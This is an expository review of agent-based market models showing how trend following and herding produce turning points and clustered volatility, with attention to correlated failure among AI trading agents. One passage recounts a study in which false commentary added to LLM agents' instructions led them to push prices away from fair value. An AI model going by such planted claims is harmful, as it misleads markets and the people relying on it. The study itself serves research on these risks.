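# Trend-Following Herding and Correlated Failure Among AI Trading Systems: What Agent-Based Market Models Predict and Where They Fail

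## Trend following, herding and the kinds of AI trader

Trend following means buying an asset because its price has been rising and selling it because its price has been falling. Herding is the tendency of many traders to act alike at about the same time. Economists have long suspected that both contribute to bubbles and crashes, partly because the largest price moves often come with little or no news, as Farmer and Joshi point out in *The price dynamics of common trading strategies*.

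Much of the theory comes from agent-based models, which simulate how a market price emerges from many interacting decision rules. The researcher writes a rule for each type of trader (say, "buy if the price rose last week"), lets the traders send orders, and studies the resulting prices. Most of these rules represent human traders. But financial firms increasingly use AI language models to read news and to generate or screen trading decisions, as Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026) note in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*. Bodies such as the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, worry that such systems may trade alike.

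### How orders move prices

Traders buy and sell by sending orders to an exchange. A market order is a request to trade immediately at the best available price. A limit order is a request to trade only at a stated price or better, so it may wait a long time or never be filled. When people want to buy more shares at the current price than others want to sell, someone has to supply the difference, usually at a higher price.

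In Farmer and Joshi's model a market maker supplies it. This is a dealer who fills whatever orders the other traders leave unmatched and then shifts the price according to the net order ω, total purchases minus total sales:

log P(t+1) − log P(t) = ω / λ

P is the price and λ is the market's liquidity, the net order (in shares) that would multiply the price by e, or about 2.72. If λ is one million shares, net purchases of 10,000 shares raise the price by about 1%. In a market with half the liquidity, they raise it by about 2%. This effect is called price impact. The formula is a first approximation, because in real markets doubling the size of an order less than doubles its impact. It also has no term for who sent the orders or why.

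How far a sale moves the price depends heavily on who is ready to buy. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a study of failures in AI trading systems, simulates a thinly traded stock worth $100. Selling 120,000 shares, about $12 million, over ten minutes lowers its price by 2.6%. The fall stops there because other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar that the price is below $100. The seller sells 200 shares a second, so buying matches selling when the price is about $2.50 too low. With nobody buying, the same sales would lower the price by about $48, even with the price impact per share that the simulation uses for calm conditions. When prices have been swinging, the simulation raises that impact up to fivefold.

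### Value traders, trend followers and noise traders

Fundamental value is what an asset is worth given its expected income. If a share will pay $5 a year indefinitely and investors want a 5% return for taking that risk, the share is worth $5 / 0.05 = $100, even if it trades at $130. Outside a simulation, nobody can look this number up, so investors estimate the future income and the return that the risk warrants, and they disagree.

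*How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction* describes a toy market with three types of participant that recur throughout the literature. Value traders, or fundamentalists, buy when the price is below their estimate of fundamental value and sell when it is above. Trend followers, or chartists, buy after rises and sell after falls. Noise traders send orders that are random with respect to both trend and value.

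*Herding, Trend Chasing and Market Volatility* (Di Guilmi, He and Li, 2013) makes the value traders' demand proportional to the gap F − P between fundamental value and price. It also caps the trend follower's position, on the grounds that traders have limited wealth and grow cautious when the price is far from its trend. Farmer and Joshi's trend follower holds a position proportional to the change in the (log) price over the last θ periods. The choice of θ matters because the same trader can follow the trend over months and trade against it over hours.

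Value traders create negative feedback, in which a change triggers a response that counteracts it, as when a thermostat turns on the heating after the temperature drops. Trend followers create positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same. When the price rises slightly, they buy, which raises the price further and gives them a reason to buy more.

Two numbers measure the strength of these loops. Correction strength, α, is the share of the gap between price and fundamental value that value traders' orders close in one period. With α = 0.1 and a price $10 below value, their buying raises the price by $1. Trend strength, β, is the price change that trend followers' orders cause in one period, divided by the average recent price change. With β = 0.5 and an average recent rise of $2 a day, their buying adds another $1. Each number combines how strongly the traders respond, how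 much money they trade and how far their orders move the price, so either can change even if no trader adopts a new rule.

Trend following can be rational if traders take time to digest news. Prices then move gradually toward their new level, and someone who buys after the first part of the move can profit from the rest. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, observe that trend following makes no sense if prices already reflect all available information.

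Researchers test such models partly by checking whether they reproduce two patterns seen in real markets, turning points and volatility clustering. A turning point is when a sustained rise in prices becomes a fall, or the reverse. Volatility clustering is the tendency of large price changes to follow large ones and small changes to follow small ones. The absolute or squared values of successive returns are correlated, even though the returns themselves are almost uncorrelated. After a 4% fall today, a large move tomorrow is more likely, but its direction is hard to predict.

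### Three routes to herding

Economists use "herding" in a broad sense, for any similar action at about the same time, and in a narrow one. Bikhchandani and Sharma reserve the word for investors who change their decision on learning what others have done, and call the rest "spurious herding". The broad sense is enough for studying the size of a price fall, since the price responds to orders whatever the motive, but the motive matters a great deal for preventing the next fall.

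**Imitation.** Suppose investors decide one after another whether to buy an asset. Each has a private hint that is correct with probability p, a little above one half, and can see the earlier decisions but not the hints behind them. Bikhchandani and Sharma show that once buyers outnumber refusers by two, the next investor should buy whatever her own hint, because the earlier decisions outweigh it. Her purchase reveals nothing about her hint, so the next investor is in the same position, and everyone after her buys too. With p = 0.55, the crowd settles on the wrong choice 43.4% of the time, hardly better than the 45% for a single investor acting alone. If 100 investors pooled their hints and followed the majority, they would be wrong only about 16% of the time.

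This example assumes that everyone can buy at the same price, which is rarely true of shares. Avery and Zemsky (1998), in *Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, let the price adjust after each trade. If traders are unsure only about how some event affects the asset's value, the adjustment prevents herding. Herding returns when they are also unsure whether the event has happened, but it causes short-run mispricing only if they are unsure about the quality of other traders' information as well.

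**A common signal.** Investors can also act alike because they have all read the same news. If interest rates rise and investors want a 6% return instead of 5% on the share in the earlier example, its value drops from $100 to about $83. Investors who sell at $95 on that news are reacting to the lower value, not copying each other. Bikhchandani and Sharma call this outcome efficient, which seems right as long as the news is true.

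Many traders share a constraint, a loss limit that makes them sell once their losses reach a set size. In the model in *Liquidity Black Holes* (Morris and Shin, 2004), traders with short horizons have such limits and keep them private. When the price nears the limits, a sale by any of these traders gives the others more reason to sell, much as withdrawals from a shaky bank give other depositors a reason to withdraw. An essay from the early 2000s, also titled *Liquidity Black Holes*, reports that UK insurers sold shares in response to falling share prices.

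Suppose that 40 funds sell the same share in one afternoon and its price drops from $100 to $90. The trading record could be the same under at least three explanations. Two respected funds may have sold early, and the other 38 heard about it and concluded that the two knew something. The central bank may have raised interest rates at noon, and each fund decided independently to sell. Or one fund may have sold shares to pay its pensioners, which pushed the price to $97 and breached the loss limits of several others; their forced sales pushed it to $94, which triggered more forced sales.

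Each cause would need a different remedy. Hiding the funds' trades from one another would stop the imitation but not the trades prompted by interest-rate news or loss limits. Looser loss limits would stop the forced sales but leave the other causes in place. Researchers can seldom tell from records of holdings and prices which cause was at work, though Bikhchandani and Sharma think they can sometimes separate out reactions to public news. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York (2015) makes the related criticism that earlier empirical researchers looked for clusters of trades and treated any they found as herding.

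In the loss-limit version of the afternoon, the funds did not need to observe one another. Each watched the price, so one fund's sale affected the others by lowering it. Trend followers affect one another in the same way, because they all react to the recent price change and their own orders alter it. An interest rate can also be a common signal, but selling shares does not change it.

AI traders can also influence one another through the market without communicating. Li and Bandyopadhyay simulate a market with 15 trading programs, or agents, whose decisions come from a large language model (LLM). Each agent sees the recent price, the size of the best offers to buy and sell, and the current news, but not the other agents' identities or reasoning. Because the agents act in sequence, earlier agents can change the market that later ones face, so Li and Bandyopadhyay do not equate the lack of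 communication with independence.

### When trading alike does harm

Correlated trading can move prices closer to fundamental value, so it is not itself a failure. If a stock is worth $120 and trades at $100, its price reaches $120 sooner when every trader buys. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) simulates a market in which LLM agents trade alongside noise traders while the asset's fundamental value jumps from $100 to $120 and later drops to $90. The price stayed closer to fundamental value when the proportion of LLM agents was higher.

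The researchers then added commentary to every agent's instructions, in every round, asserting that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high. With this commentary, a larger share of LLM agents moved the price further from fundamental value. The agents were as ready to agree as before, but what they agreed on was now false. The design contributed a good deal to the first result, because the agents received a reliable estimate of fundamental value, which real traders do not have.

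Correlated failure is the harmful case: many systems make the same costly error, or sell, at the same time, so that their losses do not average out. Ross and colleagues give the arithmetic. Take N traders whose errors each have variance σ² and an average pairwise correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is

(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding traders shrinks the first term but does not change the second. With 100 traders and ρ = 0.25, the average error varies as much as it would with about four independent traders. This effective number of traders stays at about four however many more are added.

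### Three kinds of automated trader

Automated traders differ in where their decision rules come from, and this affects what a market model can assume about them.

**Hand-coded rules.** A programmer decides what the program observes and what it does in response. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI trading systems, gives the example of a program that buys when the price crosses its moving average. If it buys on an upward crossing, it is a trend follower by design, and anyone with access to the code can confirm this. Such programs act within microseconds to milliseconds. *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) used London Stock Exchange messages to time races between traders trying to exploit the same momentary price, and found that the typical race lasted 5 to 10 microseconds.

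**Reinforcement-learning agents** learn a trading rule by trial and error from rewards. According to the review *Reinforcement Learning in Financial Decision Making* (2025), they typically observe the list of waiting orders, recent price moves, trading volumes and the spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices). *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a set of test environments, includes a simple currency trader. At each step, the program bets that the euro will rise or fall against the dollar, or stays out. Its reward is the profit or loss on the position it held, minus a commission whenever it changes position.

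That reward does not depend on fundamental value. If price rises in the training data tended to continue, the program could well learn to follow trends without anyone intending it. Training is slow, but a small network, once trained, can act within milliseconds or less. There is less evidence from live markets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that a well-known study of programs for selling large blocks of shares tested them on a year and a half of historical Nasdaq data, not in live trading. One documented live use is an order type that makes both parties to a trade wait briefly. Nasdaq (2023) announced its regulatory approval, and the news report *Nasdaq gets SEC nod for first exchange AI-driven order type* identifies the technique as reinforcement learning. But an order type governs how an exchange handles an order that someone else has decided to place.

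**LLM agents.** A language model can take in news, company filings, social media posts and price charts as well as numbers. In Li and Bandyopadhyay's market, each agent also receives a mandate, such as preserving capital, and a statement of its cash and shares. The agent returns an action, a limit price, a quantity and a short reason. A model's tendencies come from its training text, later tuning and current instructions, so nobody can tell in advance whether it will follow trends. Xia and colleagues place its decisions on a timescale of seconds or longer, and minutes to hours when the system searches through longer plans.

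That rules out the races Aquilina and colleagues timed, but such agents could still play a part in faster trading. Xia and colleagues describe combined designs in which slower reasoning sets the strategy and quick rules handle urgent decisions. They also list ways in which agents with similar models and training data might reinforce trends or rush to exit their positions together. They call these risks plausible but note a lack of studies on the market impact of such agents at scale.

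Price impact works the same way for AI traders as for human ones, because net selling lowers the price whoever places the orders. The rest of the mechanism depends on behavior. The older models assume that some traders buy because the price has risen, that enough of them do so at the same time, and that they trade with a lot of money relative to value traders. It is an empirical question whether these assumptions hold for AI traders, which may follow rules that nobody wrote down.

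## How the models turn trend following into turning points and clustered volatility

Suppose that the older assumptions do hold, and some traders buy because the price has risen. Correction strength (α) and trend strength (β) are then enough to build a small but complete market. Take a share whose fundamental value stays at $100, and let x(t) be the gap between its price and that value at step t, where a step might be a minute or a day. In each step, value traders' orders close a share α of the gap, and trend followers' orders add β times the latest price change:

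x(t+1) = x(t) − αx(t) + β[x(t) − x(t−1)] + news

Collecting the terms gives

x(t+1) = (1 + β − α)x(t) − βx(t−1) + news

"News" here covers every price change that neither group causes, so it includes the orders of noise traders.

### A price that turns by itself

In this example, α = 0.1 and β = 0.95. The price is $100 until one large purchase lifts it to $110, and no news arrives after that.

| Step | Price | Effect of value traders' next orders | Effect of trend followers' next orders |
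|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $110.00 | −$1.00 | +$9.50 |
| 1 | $118.50 | −$1.85 | +$8.08 |
| 2 | $124.73 | −$2.47 | +$5.91 |
| 3 | $128.17 | −$2.82 | +$3.27 |
| 4 | $128.62 | −$2.86 | +$0.43 |
| 5 | $126.19 | −$2.62 | −$2.31 |

Trend followers react first to the purchase and then to the rises that their own buying has caused. Value traders sell more as the gap widens, so each rise is smaller than the last. By step 4 the latest rise is only 45 cents. The buying it prompts would lift the price by 43 cents, but the value traders' selling would lower it by $2.86. The price therefore falls, which gives trend followers a reason to sell too.

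Trend followers buy only while the price is rising, but value traders sell for as long as it is too high. A slowdown in the rise is therefore enough to make the price start falling, even if there is no bad news and nobody changes their mind about what the share is worth.

The overshoot on the way down has the same cause. At step 8 the price is $106.54, so value traders have almost stopped selling. But the price has just fallen by $7.91, so trend followers sell enough to lower it by another $7.52. It falls below fundamental value, bottoms out at $77.83 in step 13 and peaks again at $117.37 in step 23.

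### When the swings die out

These swings shrink over time. To find out when they do so in general, try a solution of the form x(t) = zᵗ, which works if

z² − (1 + β − α)z + β = 0

Any gap eventually disappears if both solutions for z, which may be complex numbers, are smaller than 1 in size. That holds when

β < 1 and 0 < α < 2(1 + β)

The condition on β matters most. The product of the two solutions is β, so when the price swings, the size of the swings is multiplied by √β at each step. The swings shrink if β is below 1 and grow if it is above 1. The lower limit on α means that some traders must trade on value, because otherwise nothing pulls the price back. The upper limit rules out value traders who overreact. With β = 0 and α = 2.5, they would turn a gap of +$10 into −$15 and then into +$22.50.

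With α = 0.1, the price creeps back to value without crossing it as long as β is below about 0.47. Above that it overshoots. If news keeps arriving, independent from step to step and equally variable throughout, the variance of the gap settles at

(1 + β) / [α(1 − β)(2 + 2β − α)]

times the variance of the news. The table below gives the results for α = 0.1, with the typical gap (its standard deviation) for news that typically moves the price by $1.

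| β | Variance of gap ÷ variance of news | Typical gap | After a single shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.3 | $2.30 | The gap shrinks by 10% a step |
| 0.5 | 10.3 | $3.20 | The gap shrinks, with a barely visible overshoot |
| 0.95 | 103 | $10.10 | Swings of about 20 steps, each about 40% smaller than the last |
| 1.05 | No limit | No limit | Swings of about 20 steps, each about 63% larger than the last |

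Raising β from 0 to 0.5 doubles the variance, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.95 multiplies the variance by ten. A market could therefore take on a lot of trend following with little visible effect, then become much more volatile after a small further increase.

β depends on the trend followers' combined demand relative to the depth of the market, so their number alone does not determine it. Suppose 1,000 trend followers each buy 50 shares for every dollar the price has just risen, and net purchases of 100,000 shares raise the price by a dollar. Then β is 50,000 / 100,000 = 0.5. Another 1,000 identical traders would raise β to 1 if the market stayed as deep as before, but if it now took 200,000 shares to move the price by a dollar, β would still be 0.5.

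A loss of depth can also make a stable market unstable. A market with α = 0.1 and β = 0.6 is stable. Halving its depth doubles the effect of every order, so α becomes 0.2, β becomes 1.2, and the swings grow. The stronger correction doesn't prevent this, because this market is stable only if β stays below 1, whatever α is.

### What constant strengths cannot explain

The α–β market describes real prices poorly. When β is above 1, its swings grow forever, which no real price's swings do. When β is below 1, its price changes are far too easy to predict. The correlation between one price change and the next is β − α/2, or 0.9 in the example above, so traders could profit by buying after each rise. Daily returns in real markets have almost no such correlation.

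The α–β market also doesn't produce the kind of volatility clustering seen in real markets, where the correlation between the sizes of price changes stays positive over several weeks and fades slowly (Cont 2005, *Volatility Clustering in Financial Markets*). When β is high, large changes follow large ones, but in the same direction. The unpredictable part of each change has the same variance in every step, so there are no calm or turbulent periods beyond the swings themselves.

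Researchers have dealt with these defects by letting the strengths vary with the size of the trend in one family of models, with recent profits in another, and with the opinions of other traders in a third.

### Trend followers who run out of money

Chiarella (1992), in *The Dynamics of Speculative Behaviour*, showed that a market of value traders and trend followers can behave in several ways, depending on the model's parameters. The trend followers' demand is S-shaped: it rises steeply while the trend is weak, then levels off when the trend is strong because traders' wealth is limited.

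This stops the swings from growing forever. When the swings are small, trend followers respond at full strength, and with β above 1 the swings widen. As they widen, trend followers' demand levels off, so they order less per dollar of price change and the effective β falls. The swings stop growing when the effective β averages 1. For example, if β = 1.05 in the α–β market and trend followers' orders can never move the price by more than $5 a step, the price settles into a lasting cycle of roughly $7 either side of value.

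Kurth and Bouchaud (2026), in *Stationary Distributions of the Mode-switching Chiarella Model*, use a current form of the model in continuous time, in which trend followers watch a moving average of past price changes. In the symbols used here, the price converges to value if

β < 1 + α/m

where m is the rate at which trend followers forget old price changes. If they forget 5% a day and value traders close 10% of the gap a day, β can go as high as 3. With a long memory, trend followers respond slowly to a new rise, which gives value traders time to pull the price back. The limit of 1 in the smallest model therefore belongs to trend followers who look only at the latest change.

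Kurth and Bouchaud disprove the common assumption among economists that a noisy market has two favored price levels, one above value and one below, exactly when the noise-free market cycles. If the trend is slow and demand saturates at once, trend followers push the price with a constant force C in one direction for a long time. Value traders balance that push when the gap between price and value reaches C/α. Random shocks scatter the price around this point with a standard deviation of σ/√(2α), where σ measures the strength of the noise. The market has separate "expensive" and "cheap" states only if C/α is larger than this scatter, which requires α to be below 2C²/σ².

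With one set of parameters, the noise-free price settles at fundamental value whenever α is above about 0.05, but the noisy price keeps its two favored levels until α reaches 0.1. Between those thresholds, the noisy price spends most of its time away from value, although the noise-free equations imply that it stays close. Strong enough noise, however, merges the two levels into one.

### Traders who follow recent profits

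The next family of models lets traders change their rule. Brock and Hommes, in *Rational Animal Spirits*, treat a market as a competition between trading rules, in which traders move toward those that have earned more. Hommes (2005), in *Heterogeneous Agent Models*, sets out the version that the two published in 1998. The share of traders using rule h is

share of h at time t = exp(b·U_h(t−1)) / Σ_k exp(b·U_k(t−1))

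The sum runs over all the available rules. A rule's score, U_h, is its latest profit minus the cost of using it, plus a fraction of its previous score. The intensity of choice, b, measures how strongly traders respond to differences in score. (Hommes writes it as β, but it is unrelated to trend strength.) If one of two rules scores one point higher than the other, it attracts half the traders at b = 0, about 73% at b = 1 and about 97% at b = 3.6.

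In the simplest case, value traders predict that the gap will close at once, and their research costs 1 point per period. Trend followers predict, for free, that the gap will be g times as large as the last one they saw. This is a somewhat different trader from the trend follower of the α–β market, because it extrapolates the mispricing itself. The price then obeys

(1 + r)x(t) = n·g·x(t−1)

where r is the interest rate and n is the share of trend followers. Hommes illustrates this with g = 1.2 and r = 10%, so the gap grows only while n is above 1.1/1.2, or about 92%.

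When the stock trades at its fundamental value, neither rule makes money but research still costs money, so traders abandon it for trend following. If b is above about 2.4, more than 92% of them do, and even the slightest disturbance then grows into a bubble or a slump.

The price's return toward fundamental value depends on trading profits. Trend followers hold the overpriced share, and value traders have bet against it. The overpricing can grow by at most 9% a period (1.2/1.1), while trend followers forgo 10% interest on the money they have invested in it. Trend followers therefore lose and value traders gain, and the difference in their profits rises with the square of the gap between price and fundamental value. Once that difference exceeds the cost of research, traders go back to research and the gap narrows until research is no longer worth paying for. For moderate b, trend following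 and the return to research can balance at a lasting mispricing. When b is above about 3.3, the price cycles around such a level, and at still higher values it fluctuates chaotically. With a little noise added, it also jumps between overpricing and underpricing.

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that markets would drive out such traders, since anyone who buys high and sells low goes broke. Hommes's examples show that this need not happen, even if research is free. In one, value traders compete with permanent optimists and permanent pessimists. When traders always choose the rule with the highest recent profit, the price follows a four-period cycle in which all three groups earn the same on average.

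These models are existence proofs that profit-chasing can keep destabilizing rules in use, and their numbers are chosen for illustration. An interest rate of 10% per period, for example, would suit periods of a year or more, not days. The optimist–pessimist market is also flawed because its cycles are regular enough for an alert trader to exploit.

### Opinions that spread

Traders may also change their rule because they meet someone who uses another one. *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment* (Kirman, 1993) starts from the puzzling observation that ants with two identical food sources tend to crowd around one of them and later switch to the other.

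Imagine 100 traders who each hold one of two opinions. Two of them meet at random, and the first adopts the second's opinion with probability 0.99. There is also a small probability, ε, that the first changes opinion without any persuasion. If ε is above 0.01, the group usually stays near an even split. Below 0.01 it spends most of its time close to unanimity, first on one side and then on the other. (The threshold of 0.01 is 0.99/99, so it gets lower as the group gets larger.)

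The traders in this example learn nothing about the share, and neither opinion is better than the other. Their near-unanimity eventually breaks down. Kirman equates the herding described in the financial literature with the long-run pattern of this kind of random process. If the two opinions are "trade on value" and "follow the trend", the market alternates between long spells of each.

Lux and Marchesi combined contagion with profit-seeking in *Scaling and Criticality in a Stochastic Multi-Agent Model of a Financial Market*. Their chartists are either optimists, who buy, or pessimists, who sell, and they switch between the two according to the majority opinion among chartists and the direction of the price. Traders also switch between chartism and value trading by comparing the profits of each. This comparison is slightly unfair to value traders, because chartists count gains they have already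 made, whereas value traders count gains they expect when the price returns to value, discounted for the wait.

While the price is near fundamental value, neither chartists nor value traders have much of an advantage, so the share of chartists drifts more or less at random. The market absorbs disturbances until that share passes a critical level, after which small imbalances between optimists and pessimists grow and the price starts to swing sharply. The swings open gaps between price and value that value traders can expect to profit from, so chartists switch to value trading. Cont describes the market as stable most of the time, with outbreaks of volatility that end quickly.

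The simulated returns look realistic. The probability of a price change above a given size falls roughly as that size to the power 2.6, so changes twice as large are about six times rarer. Under a normal distribution, a change of six standard deviations is more than a million times rarer than one of three. Volatility also stays high or low for long periods. The fundamental value in the model follows a random walk with normally distributed steps, so the extreme moves and volatility clusters must come from the trading.

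It is harder to say which part of the trading produces the turning points and clustered volatility. Cont warns that in complicated models it is often unclear which feature generates the realistic pattern, or whether all of them are necessary. Lux and Marchesi's traders, for example, respond to the trend, the majority, realized profits and expected profits at once.

### Why the clusters need not come from strong trends

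The simpler model in Franke and Westerhoff's *Why a Simple Herding Model May Generate the Stylized Facts* (2011) makes the cause easier to trace. It combines a price that responds to net orders, herding between trend following and value trading, a rush to value trading when the mispricing becomes large, and more randomness in trend followers' orders than in value traders' orders. Franke and Westerhoff chose the parameters so that simulated returns would resemble those of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

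The first ingredient is the market maker from Farmer and Joshi's model. Let s be the share of trend followers, and measure prices in logarithms. With Franke and Westerhoff's estimates, the price changes each day by about

0.002(1 − s) × (value − price) + 0.023s × (latest price change) + noise

So α is at most 0.002 and β at most 0.023, even if every trader follows the trend. Value traders alone would need about 350 trading days to close half of a gap between price and value, and trend followers add very little to a price move. This market is far from β = 1. The estimates have to be small, because larger ones would make daily returns predictable.

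The turbulence comes instead from a random term that Franke and Westerhoff add to each group's orders to represent the ways real traders depart from the simple rule. The term has a standard deviation of 1.851 for trend followers and 0.782 for value traders, so a market made up entirely of trend followers is about 2.4 times as volatile as one made up entirely of value traders. Volatility therefore rises and falls as traders switch between the two groups.

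The random term applies to the average member of the group, so it does not shrink as the group grows, whereas the average of independent errors would. It must therefore represent errors or whims that many trend followers share, which is a strong assumption. These correspond to the ρσ² term in the earlier formula for correlated errors. The model shows how they would affect prices but does not explain why trend followers share them.

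Herding and the rush to value trading both work through one index, S. Each day, a trend follower becomes a value trader with probability 0.05·exp(S), and a value trader becomes a trend follower with probability 0.05·exp(−S), where

S = −0.155 + 1.299 × (share of value traders − share of trend followers) + 12.648 × (gap)²

The first number represents a slight bias toward trend following. With equal groups and no mispricing, 4.3% of trend followers and 5.8% of value traders switch each day. The second term represents herding. When 90% of traders follow the trend and there is no mispricing, 1.5% of trend followers switch each day, compared with 16.5% of value traders.

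The last term moves traders back to trading on value. It depends on the square of the gap between price and value, so a mispricing of 2% has almost no effect, but one of 20% has a large effect. In the market with 90% trend followers, their share starts to shrink once the price is about 9% above value. The herding term still pulls traders back toward the trend, however, and a 9% gap is too small to overcome that pull completely. If the gap reaches about 15% and persists, the share of trend followers keeps falling until about nine in ten traders trade on value. The gap usually persists for a while because value traders correct it slowly.

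Franke and Westerhoff justify this term with survey evidence that professionals increasingly expect a return to fundamental value as the price moves further from it. That seems reasonable for a share whose value people roughly agree on, but less convincing for an asset nobody knows how to value, where people can take a high price itself as evidence that the asset is worth more.

Together, these parts produce an irregular cycle. When the price is near value, traders drift into trend following, partly out of bias and partly because others are doing so. Volatility rises with the share of trend followers. Eventually, a run of large random moves carries the price far from value, and traders rush back to value trading. Volatility drops, the gap between price and value slowly closes, and the drift toward trend following can begin again.

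In a simulation of 6,867 days, or about 27 years, value traders usually outnumber trend followers. One episode begins around day 1,750, when trend followers make up 18% of the market and the price is within 4% of value. Their share climbs to almost 80% over the next eight months. Then a series of shocks pushes the price so far above value that most trend followers switch to value trading over the following months.

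In this model, unlike in the usual story of a bubble, turbulent periods occur when the price is close to fundamental value, because that is when trend following spreads. Large mispricings occur in calm markets, where most traders are betting on a correction but the price corrects only slowly.

One of Franke and Westerhoff's simplifications does damage the results. They keep fundamental value constant, so the price always returns to the same level eventually. Pruna, Polukarov and Jennings (2016), in *A new structural stochastic volatility model of asset pricing*, tested a closely related version and found that over a quarter of the simulated price series kept returning to a fixed average, which real share prices don't do. When they let fundamental value follow a random walk instead, the proportion dropped below 5%. Volatility still clustered, so the clustering does not depend on a fixed fundamental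 value.

### What the models predict

Volatility can also cluster because large shocks have different effects from small ones. Gaunersdorfer, Hommes and Wagener (2008), in *Bifurcation Routes to Volatility Clustering under Evolutionary Learning*, study a market of value traders and chartists in which two price patterns can be stable at once. The price can stay at fundamental value or cycle around it. After a small shock the price returns to fundamental value, but a large shock can push it into the cycle, where the swings continue without further news until another shock ends them. He, Li and Wang (2015), in *Volatility Clustering*, derive the conditions under which both patterns are stable in a related model. They find that volatility clusters when neither group dominates the market, and more strongly when traders switch strategies often.

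In the α–β market, a shock ten times as large causes swings ten times as large, and whether they die out depends only on α and β. A market with two stable patterns can recover from a hundred small shocks but not from a large one, so a long calm period is weak evidence that it is stable.

All these models make conditional predictions. If trend followers' orders grow relative to market depth, and nothing else changes, the price moves further from value. If research costs more than it earns when the price is correct, traders stop doing it, and the price becomes easier to push away from value. If trend followers share random departures from their rule, volatility rises with their share of the market. A new rule, a new group of traders or a change in depth can alter these conditions, and the predictions then no longer hold.

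These models do not predict when a crash will happen. Hommes illustrates the difficulty by forecasting returns in a model market with four competing trading rules. The forecasting method finds past periods that resemble the latest one and averages what followed them. It predicts returns much better than guessing the average when the market is chaotic but free of noise, but its accuracy deteriorates quickly as noise increases. The start, direction and length of a bubble then become hard to predict, even though the traders' rules are fairly simple and don't change.

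Franke and Westerhoff's simulation has the same limitation. Its equations and parameters stayed the same for all 6,867 days. Most spells of trend following were short, but one lasted about 300 days because the random shocks took that long to push the price far enough from value.

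## What changes when traders differ in speed and information

All the trend followers in the α–β market react to the latest price change, so they buy and sell at the same time. Real traders' reaction times range from microseconds to months. This variety helps break up the herd, provided that enough money is trading on value, because slow traders may still be buying when fast ones have started to sell.

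### Slower trend followers

Suppose that trend followers react to the average price change over the last d steps. That average is [x(t) − x(t−d)]/d, so the market becomes

x(t+1) = x(t) − αx(t) + β[x(t) − x(t−d)]/d + news

If the price rises by $1 at every step, the trend followers' orders still add β dollars a step, however long the window is. If it jumps by $1 once, their response to that jump adds β/d dollars in each of the next d steps, or β dollars in total. A longer window therefore spreads their response over more steps without reducing its total.

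To find the β at which the market loses stability, try x(t) = zᵗ again:

z − (1 − α + β/d) + (β/d)z⁻ᵈ = 0

At the limit, swings neither grow nor shrink, so z has size 1. Write it as cos ω + i sin ω, where 2π/ω is the number of steps in a full swing. The imaginary and real parts of the equation then give

β = d sin ω / sin(dω)

α = 1 − cos ω + sin ω tan(dω/2)

For a given α, the smallest positive ω that solves the second equation can be substituted into the first to find β. With α = 0.1 and d = 2, for example, ω is about 0.257 and β is about 1.03.

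| Window d | Limit on β when α = 0.1 | Length of a swing at that limit | Limit on β when α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 20 steps | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.03 | 24 steps | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.14 | 35 steps | 1.01 |
| 10 | 1.32 | 50 steps | 1.03 |
| 20 | 1.71 | 74 steps | 1.06 |

When α is small, the limit is roughly 1 + α(d − 1)/3. Mixing speeds raises the limit almost as much as slowing everyone down. If half the trend strength comes from traders with d = 1 and half from traders with d = 10, the limit at α = 0.1 is 1.28.

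In the last column, where value traders close only 1% of the gap per step, a ten-step window raises the limit by just 3%. As α approaches zero, the limit approaches 1 for any mix of windows. This is because when the price rises by exactly $1 at every step, every trend follower, fast or slow, sees an average rise of $1, and their combined orders raise the price by β dollars. The rise sustains itself if β is 1 and accelerates if β is above 1. As in Kurth and Bouchaud's model, slower trend followers help only by giving value traders more time, so they help little where few people trade on value.

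A positive α assumes that value traders keep buying for as long as the price is too low. Farmer and Joshi point out that such traders could accumulate an unlimited number of shares. A more cautious value trader holds a position proportional to the gap between price and value, and sells as the gap narrows. But those sales push the price away from value by as much as the purchases pushed it closer. In one of their examples, the value changes once and the price never fully adjusts. If the traders' capital is half the market's liquidity, the price moves only a third of the way to the new value.

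Farmer and Joshi avoid this problem with traders who buy when the price is far below value and hold until it has reached or passed value. Prices then track value loosely without traders building up unlimited positions, but they can stay above or below value for a long time.

### How fast trading becomes a slow trader's signal

Farmer and Joshi's trend followers differ from those in the α–β market because the price change over the last θ steps sets their position, not their order. They buy after a rise and sell the same amount θ steps later, when that rise drops out of the window. Price changes r then follow

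r(t+1) = (c/λ)[r(t) − r(t−θ)] + noise

where c measures the size of their positions and λ is liquidity. With θ = 1, the market is stable if c/λ is below 1, but the rule amplifies noise well before that point. At c/λ = 0.5, the variance of price changes is 1.5 times that of the noise, and at 0.9 it is 6.8 times. Traders who bet against recent price changes can amplify noise too.

A longer window makes this market less stable because these traders respond to the total change over the window. At θ = 10, that change is ten times the one-step change in a steady rise, and the limit on c/λ falls from 1 to about 0.52. Slow traders therefore calm a market only if watching longer trends doesn't also lead them to take bigger positions.

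Trend followers amplify price swings of a particular length, which depends on their window. With c/λ = 0.2 and θ = 10, price changes are positively correlated from one step to the next but negatively correlated 11 steps apart. The trend followers strengthen swings of about 22 steps and slightly weaken those of about 11. This somewhat supports the hope that traders with different windows would disturb the price differently.

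Farmer and Joshi then simulated 1,200 value traders and 1,200 trend followers whose windows ranged from 1 to 100 days, using dividends on American shares from 1889 to 1984 as a rough guide to value. When value traders began to correct a mispricing, their orders moved the price, which brought in the trend followers with the shortest windows. Those traders extended the move and brought in successively slower ones, so their trades reinforced one another rather than cancelling out. The price often overshot value, and a mispricing in the opposite direction built up.

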